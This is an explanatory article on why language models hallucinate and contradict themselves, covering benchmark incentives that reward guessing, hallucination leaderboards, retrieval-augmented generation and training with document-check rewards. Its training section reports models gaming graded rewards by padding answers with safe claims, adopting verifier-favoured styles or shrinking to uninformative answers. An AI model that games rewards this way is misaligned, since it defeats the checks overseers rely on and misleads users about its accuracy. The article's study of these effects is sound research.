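# Methods for reducing hallucination and contradiction in language models

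## What hallucination and contradiction are, why they arise and how they are counted

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece at a time, and the answer usually reads well whether or not it is correct. Researchers call a model's plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or has no support in the document a user supplied. A model contradicts itself when it makes two statements that cannot both be true, either within one answer or in answers to separate questions.

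Hallucination and contradiction often occur together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These answers contradict each other, and all three are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

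One group of remedies, called grounding, ties a model's statements to evidence outside the model, such as a document that a reader can check. Another estimates the model's confidence and has it abstain (decline to answer) when confidence is low. A third removes contradictions among a model's answers, in the hope that more of the answers will then be correct. Whether this works depends largely on where the errors come from, and they start in training.

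### How a language model learns

Training begins with a large collection of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token). The −log term is small when that probability is one half and large when it is one in a million.

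This stage produces a pretrained model, also called a base model. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over text, and nothing in the process labels statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern from them.

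Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start by training it to imitate example conversations, and then train it on feedback. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers (usually through a second model that predicts their preferences), from another AI system, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

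Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which this second stage reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But it can also worsen a model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

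### Wrong about the world, about a source, or about itself

A model's output can be wrong about the world, as when it gets someone's birthday wrong, but in many uses the relevant standard is a source. If a user asks for a summary of a company report, and the summary gives a profit of 12 million where the report gives 2 million, the summary is wrong even if the report's figure later turns out to be a misprint. A summary can also add a true fact that isn't in the document. Someone who has to trace every line back to the document would still count that as a hallucination.

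Researchers make roughly this distinction between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues describe intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones as those that contradict the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic error is DeepSeek-V3's answer when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question shows that the answer is 1.

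Unlike hallucination, contradiction can be detected without looking anything up, by comparing two answers from the same model. Because this check is easy, contradiction is an appealing training signal. Consistency, the absence of contradiction among a model's answers to related questions, is therefore a separate property from truth, and the two can combine in four ways.

Suppose a user asks a model what year Marie Curie was born and, in a separate conversation, how old she was at the end of 1903. The right answers are 1867 and 36.

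| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Birth year true** | "1867" and "36" | "1867" and "40" |
| **Birth year false** | "1863" and "40" | "1863" and "30" |

In the right-hand column, at least one answer must be false, so a contradiction proves that there is an error but does not show where it is. For the model that answers "1867" and "40", changing the age to 36 removes the contradiction, but so does changing the year to 1863, which replaces a true answer with a false one. In the left-hand column, both pairs of answers are consistent, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge.

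Real cases fall in both columns of the bottom row. The three birthdays given for Kalai are false and inconsistent. We would expect false but consistent answers when the training text repeats a misconception, because the model learns the same error from many sources. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and note that base models do reproduce such errors.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

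Bad training text is one cause, but Kalai and colleagues prove in the same paper that a well-trained base model will produce false statements even if its training text has no errors. This is surprising because a program that repeated random training documents would make no errors, and neither would one that always answered "I don't know". The proof compares the task of generating valid text with the task of judging whether a given piece of text is valid.

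Intuitively, a model that produces only valid statements can also be used to test validity. Anyone who can read its probabilities can classify a string as valid if its probability is reasonably high and invalid if it is negligible. Generating valid text is therefore at least as hard as classifying it, so when no classifier can do well, no generator can either.

To make this exact, divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of strings in each. The training text comes only from V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E. Now set an exam in which half the items are samples of training text and the other half are random members of E, and use the model to mark each item as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. Let m be the share of items this procedure gets wrong. Then

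err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the strings that pass the threshold and the total probability those strings have in the training distribution.

The proof is short. The classifier can fail in two ways.

- It can accept an error. Every error it accepts has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model's total probability on accepted errors is at least the fraction of E that the classifier accepts.
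- It can reject valid text. The training probability of everything rejected is, up to δ, the model's probability of everything rejected. That consists of rejected errors plus rejected valid strings, and the rejected valid strings add up to at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Each half of the exam has weight 1/2, so the two failure rates sum to 2m. Adding the two lines gives 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality above.

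The correction terms are small in the cases that matter. Only one of 365 dates is a person's birthday, for example, so wrong answers heavily outnumber valid ones. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the strings above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy, and a training procedure that can make this simple adjustment will tend to have made it already. A base model therefore errs at a rate of roughly 2m or more.

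This explains which errors disappear as models improve. Spelling follows patterns that a good classifier can learn, so m is close to zero and large models rarely misspell words. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so no classifier can do better than random guessing on birthdays missing from the training text. In that case, m approaches one half and the bound approaches 100%.

Alan Turing estimated the probability that the next observation would be something new as the share of observations so far that had appeared exactly once. If many of the birds in a naturalist's notebook appear only once, for example, plenty of species are probably still missing from it. The same method can estimate how much a training text leaves out. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text occur only once, then about 20% of the probability lies on birthdays the text never mentions. A calibrated base model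 will answer some questions about those birthdays anyway, with dates it could not have learned from the text. It should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

"About" is doing some work there. The exact theorem covers arbitrary facts, those with no pattern behind them, and holds with probability at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears just once with an answer, k is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. For birthdays with s = 20%, k = 364 and N = 100 million, the floor comes to roughly 18%, less δ. With only a million examples it sinks to about 8%, because the third term alone takes off nearly 12 points. So the simple rule is a statement about very large training sets. The authors also give an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and whose error rate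 stays at or below s, apart from a term that vanishes as N grows, so the floor can't be much higher than this in general.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The theorem allows for "I don't know", but a calibrated base model will abstain only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a system that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ is large and the bound doesn't imply any hallucination. The bound applies to models that imitate their training text well, and later training can make a model imitate that text less closely.

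The argument also has a consequence for contradiction that the paper doesn't discuss at length. A model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over many dates. If the spread were even, two separate attempts would agree only once in 365 times. Errors from missing knowledge should therefore tend to be inconsistent, as they were with Kalai's birthday, while errors copied from the training text should tend to repeat. A method that checks for disagreement has a good chance of catching errors from missing knowledge, but a much smaller chance of catching copied ones.

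The same inequality covers errors with causes other than missing facts. Some models are unsuited to a task. For example, a trigram model, the dominant type in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. It makes the same prediction for "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" because the pronoun is too far back, so it fails to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. The counting of Ds is a milder case. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Errors also arise when a question would take too much computation to answer, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, or when it is unlike anything in the training text.

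### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later stages of training don't thoroughly teach models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will therefore rank higher than the one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

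A review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine were graded this way and gave no credit for abstaining. They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. The exception, WildBench, uses another AI model to score answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

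OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy puts o4-mini two points ahead, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

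It is worth separating what the paper proves here from what it argues. That guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score is a matter of arithmetic. That developers' pursuit of such scores is a main reason why hallucinations persist is a claim about incentives, which the survey of benchmarks makes plausible but no experiment in the paper tests. OpenAI itself concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Still, the arithmetic carries over to training whenever the reward is also a right-or-wrong check, because the model then gains from lucky guesses directly. (Some developers have answered by rewarding calibrated confidence in training.)

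The remedy in the paper is to charge for mistakes. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1, and award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and minus t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect, if it answers,

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1−t) > (1−p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

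At t = 0 the penalty is nothing and the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; its own formula gives 3.)

Applied to the SimpleQA results, per 100 questions, the rule gives:

| | Right / wrong / abstained | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 / 75 / 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
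| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 / 26 / 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The ranking reverses once wrong answers carry an appreciable penalty. At t = 0.5, both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would outscore them. This scoring is appropriate if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The comparison is still a little unfair, because the models answered without this rule in place and might have abstained more under it.

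Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them, and hallucination researchers have studied them. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions for every question to state a confidence threshold, because otherwise each developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for everyone. They want these instructions added to mainstream benchmarks, because one more specialised hallucination test will have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. A model that responds well to such instructions answers when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below, at any threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an outsider can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking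 the model for a probability.

The scheme treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error alike. It works far better for short factual questions than for a biography, where one sentence in forty may be false. It also doesn't help when the question is ambiguous.

### Counting hallucinations: AA-Omniscience

One prominent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalize mistakes. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer in their own words, without search or other tools, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

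Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the threshold rule at t = 0.5. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that answers no questions scores 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered.

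A rate with that last denominator is easily mistaken for the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis recorded an accuracy of 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting on the first version of the test. A model with that accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86% answers 57 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 43, it gets 86% wrong, which is 37, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 6. Its net score is 57 − 37 = 20. The 86% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

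For the same reason, the hallucination rate means little by itself. A model that never answered anything would have a rate of zero. Small models can also do well on this measure. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a model with no knowledge of the language can simply decline, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Scores rose quickly on the first version. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon answered only 50% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 15%,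 so it gave 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and mostly declined to answer the rest.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced that version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. For example, at the same reasoning setting, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991, which suggests that models gained little from any public questions they had seen in training.

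Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The other rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and setting (v1.1) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
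| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |

The much-quoted 4.2% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is lower than the rate in the table. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported it in November without naming a reasoning setting. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% on medium reasoning, the lowest rate of any model, and at 11% on high, so the 4.2% almost certainly comes from the medium setting. Carbon gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which is less than 4.2% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, is third on the leaderboard at 8%.

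Which of these models is the most reliable depends on how serious a mistake is, and any ranking by net score builds in an assumption about that. Fable 5.2 leads by 13 points when a wrong answer cancels one right answer. With a penalty of 3, which is the threshold rule at t = 0.75, Fable and Carbon on high reasoning score about the same, roughly 43 and 44. With a penalty of 9, Fable falls to about −29 and Carbon to about 16. These results come from re-scoring answers to a test with a milder penalty, and Fable might well abstain more if the instructions called for it.

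Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a nine-benchmark composite that developers often cite. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for a mainstream scoreboard that penalizes bluffing, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

Each model answers each AA-Omniscience question once, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model would contradict itself on a second attempt. It also has no source documents to check answers against. Artificial Analysis covers errors of that kind in a separate test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, in which AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks and graders check each piece of work against the documents supplied with it. One material hallucination reduces the credit for that work to zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

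## Checking answers against documents

When a model's answers contradict each other, a document can show which one is wrong. Developers use documents to reduce hallucination in two ways. They can find relevant documents and give them to the model before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They can also check the model's answers against documents during training and reward the accurate ones, so that the trained model makes fewer errors even when it answers without documents.

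### From document to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, often of a hundred to a few hundred words, because a whole manual is too long to compare usefully with a one-line question. It then indexes the passages so that it can search millions of them quickly.

Some indexes record which words each passage contains. BM25, a standard formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Other indexes use a neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "heart attack" can then find a passage that mentions only "myocardial infarction".

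The system can search with the user's question as written, but this often fails in a conversation. "When did she win the second one?" contains almost nothing to search for, so a language model first rewrites it as something like "Marie Curie second Nobel Prize year". The system scores the passages against the query and keeps the best few, which some systems reorder with a slower, more accurate model. It then puts the passages in the language model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite the passage that supports each statement.

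Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. Systems today usually put all the chosen passages into one prompt, but this one read each passage separately alongside the question and combined the results. For a question x, an answer y and a passage z,

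p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the highest-ranked passages. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight of a passage, and it grows with the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer y after reading z.

Suppose the question is when Marie Curie was born, and three passages have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model gives "1867" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first passage, 0.8 after the second and 0.1 after the third, which is about someone else. The weighted sum is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.79. An answer that several passages support therefore scores well, and an irrelevant passage does little harm unless the ranking gives it a high weight.

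Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the answering model together on questions and correct answers, without labels showing which passages contained the answers. Training raised p(y | x) for the correct answer, and one way to raise it was to give more weight to passages that made that answer likely.

They also tested the effect of changing the documents by asking the system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when it used Wikipedia from the matching year, but 12% or fewer when it used Wikipedia from the wrong year. An operator can therefore update such a system's answers by replacing the documents, with no new training, but the answers are only as current as the documents.

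### Models that run their own searches

AI assistants in 2026 usually search more than once. The developer gives the model a search engine and a tool for opening pages, and the model decides how to use them. It writes a query, looks at the results, opens some of them, and then either answers or writes a new query based on what it has read.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind to check the claims of other models. In each round a language model writes a query and receives five search results. It usually picks up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full, then decides whether it has enough evidence to judge the claim. If not, it refines the query and tries again, for at most five rounds. Software cuts the collected pages into blocks, ranks the blocks by their embeddings and passes on the best, up to about 1,500 words.

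Search removes most errors on questions with short, settled answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right from memory, while Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% right with web search. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so there is hardly any room left to improve.

Google's FACTS benchmarks, which test factual accuracy in several settings, support the same conclusion. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% when answering from memory and 73.2% when it could use a search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps don't measure exactly how much search helps. Still, the three models' scores are much closer together with search, as we would expect if search makes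 up for a weak memory.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

The right passage may never reach the model. A word-based index can miss a leaflet about paracetamol when the user asks about acetaminophen, the American name for the same drug. The search tool may also fail to show the evidence. An earlier automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses only the snippets on Google's results page, and Fan and colleagues point out that these can leave out the table or footnote that decides the question. The models they tested could find the right research paper and still be unable to read it, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

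Sometimes the system finds a passage that is relevant but wrong or out of date. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 for their study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, about the standard for judging abortion restrictions. It answered with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search engine that ranks by similarity will put *Casey* near the top because so many legal texts discuss it.

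All the tools in that study searched legal databases, and some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations or able to avoid them. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4, without a legal database, did worse than any of them. The results are for the 2024 versions of these products, which their makers have since changed.

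A model may answer from what it learned in training even when the prompt contains a correct passage. Suppose a shop has just cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. Because "30 days" appears in many refund policies in the training data, the model may write 30 even with the new policy in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) finds that models given relevant text still frequently contradict it or add unsupported information. The added information may well be true. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which isn't in the source it was given.

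The opposite mistake, following an incorrect document, is also common. For *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou planted errors in documents about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. Six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the planted one more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the planted answer was wildly implausible, and more often when their confidence in their original answer was low. Training a model to follow its documents more closely will fix the refund policy error, but the model will also repeat more of the errors its documents contain.

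The last kind of failure is a citation that doesn't support its sentence. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, which is the opposite of the claim. The citation details were correct and the paper is real and on the right subject, so a reader has to read it to discover the error.

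### HalluHard: citations under test

HalluHard measures this last failure. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

For the first three subjects, the checking loop takes up to five claims from each answer and tests whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for software packages, imports or functions that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

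Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

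Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have released stronger ones since.

Without search, the model had to cite papers from memory, and a true sentence with a faulty citation counts against it. The 84% rate for Opus 4.5 on research questions therefore doesn't mean that 84% of what it wrote was false. Search lowered the rates considerably in most of the table. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, where the rates rose by 2 and 3 points, though differences that small could be chance. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 did best without search at its high reasoning setting, where it hallucinated on 25.7% of claims. More reasoning didn't help consistently. GPT-5.2 did worse at medium than at low, and Opus 4.5 scored about the same at every setting.

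Models that can search seldom invent a paper, but they still often get wrong what a paper contains. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support also fell, but only to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One proposed explanation is that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text, which the models often couldn't open. The gap between the two models may come from their choice of sources, since Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

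About 200 of HalluHard's legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues, so its results roughly update theirs. More than a year later, general-purpose models with web search still hallucinated on about a third of claims. Models may have improved in that time, but the results aren't directly comparable because the earlier study graded whole answers, while HalluHard grades single claims over three turns. Still, the rate suggests that access to sources hadn't solved the problem in law by the end of 2025.

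In subjects that call for citations, the models also hallucinated more as a conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model's input includes its earlier answers and it builds on them, which can make its answers consistent but wrong. In programming, the models hallucinated less as the conversation went on, because the follow-up questions tended to narrow to a single function or bug.

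In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models were more likely to abstain when a painting or paper was entirely made up than when it was real but little known. The training text may contain a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to prompt a guess. A model therefore most needs to search when a question is about something real but obscure.

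To test the automatic judge, two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from the research questions by hand. They agreed with each other on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict in 87.9%. That is close enough for the large differences in the table to be real, but a gap of a few points between two models means little.

### Documents as a training signal

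Retrieval doesn't change the model, which will make the same mistakes whenever it answers without documents. The alternative is to check answers against documents during training.

The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains four: her birthplace, her birth year and the two prizes. For each claim, software retrieves passages and a language model decides whether they support it. The answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported. VeriScore, one such method, can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

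A model can game a graded reward like this by padding its answers. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.90. If the model adds ten safe and obvious statements, the score rises to 28 out of 30, or 0.93, although the two errors remain and the answer is worse to read.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared VeriScore with an all-or-nothing reward. Their verifier checks the whole answer against the retrieved passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Padding an answer therefore can't make up for an error, and each extra statement adds to the risk of getting a 0.

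The verifier looks only for contradictions, so a false claim passes if none of the passages addresses it. "I don't know" also passes, so abstaining gets the same reward as a correct answer. A model optimized only for this reward would never answer a question. Longer answers are also less likely to pass. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time.

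What holds the model back is a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a known ideal solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

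(original probability of y) · e^(r/β)

An all-or-nothing reward raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. It therefore doesn't favor bland error-free answers over detailed ones, and the model can keep the style it had before this training. A graded reward keeps pushing the model towards whatever wording scores slightly higher.

The all-or-nothing reward can still shorten answers, because short ones pass more often. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are long and half are short, and 20% of the long ones and 80% of the short ones contain no errors. If training kept only the answers that pass, four out of five would be short. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which one model trained with β at 0.001 learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. They used 0.003 for the smaller of their two models but 0.001 for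 the larger, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

The training procedure samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the passing ones more likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a drawback of all-or-nothing rewards on hard prompts, since a graded reward would still favour the answer with the fewest errors.

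### Learning facts or learning to say less

Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an openly available reasoning model. The table shows results for the larger one. The first column gives the percentage of wrong claims in biographies the model wrote. The next two give the percentage of short questions it answered wrongly when it was allowed to abstain. PopQA tests single facts, and GPQA is the academic multiple-choice test. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model picks the trained model's answers over those of a reference model, so higher is better.

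| Training | Biographies | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Imitating its most accurate answers | 75.3 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| Preferring its more accurate answers | 66.9 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 51.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

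The all-or-nothing reward produced the fewest errors and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, while the graded reward lowered that score by 12.5 points. The model trained on VeriScore had shifted towards vague, high-level statements that are hard to get wrong. Rewarding general quality, as rated by another model, made biographies less accurate than before. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one sample answer, its quality rating rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

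Chen and colleagues tested variants to see whether the all-or-nothing scoring matters or the verifier's reading of the answer as a whole. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail score with a 50% threshold still made the model's answers less useful. So did asking the whole-answer verifier for a rating from 0 to 10, because the model learned which styles the verifier favoured. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted led to true but less relevant statements. Only the combination of a whole-answer check and a strict pass or fail avoided these problems.

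The biographies show most clearly what the model learned. Before training, an average biography contained 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it contained 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. Training removed about 16 wrong claims per biography and hardly any correct ones, and it taught the model no new facts.

Short questions tell the same story. From the published percentages, we can work out what happened to every 100 questions:

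| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA after | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA before | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA after | 44 | 28 | 28 |

(The paper's abstract describes the falls in wrong answers as 44.4% and 21.7%. These are percentage points, and the relative falls are 62% and 43%.)

Abstaining at random would also have reduced the number of wrong answers, so the number of right answers lost shows how well the model chose when to abstain. On PopQA, it abstained on 47 more questions than before and lost only 2 or 3 right answers. Choosing those 47 at random from the questions it used to answer would have lost about 10. On GPQA, the model lost about 5 right answers, compared with 13 for random choice. It was therefore selecting questions it was likely to get wrong, more successfully on PopQA than on GPQA.

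When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to make its best guess on every question, its accuracy was nearly the same as before training (20.6% vs. 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% vs. 48.2% on GPQA). Training left the model's knowledge about the same but changed how it used its own uncertainty, which the original model had mostly ignored when deciding whether to answer.

This helps users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but not those who need the missing fact, which only retrieval or more training text can supply. The training is also less effective when a model is confidently wrong, as with a misconception it has picked up from many sources. The documents can be used to mark such an answer as false during training, but when a similar error comes up in a new question, the model has no uncertainty that would lead it to withhold the answer.

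### What document checks assume, cost and achieve

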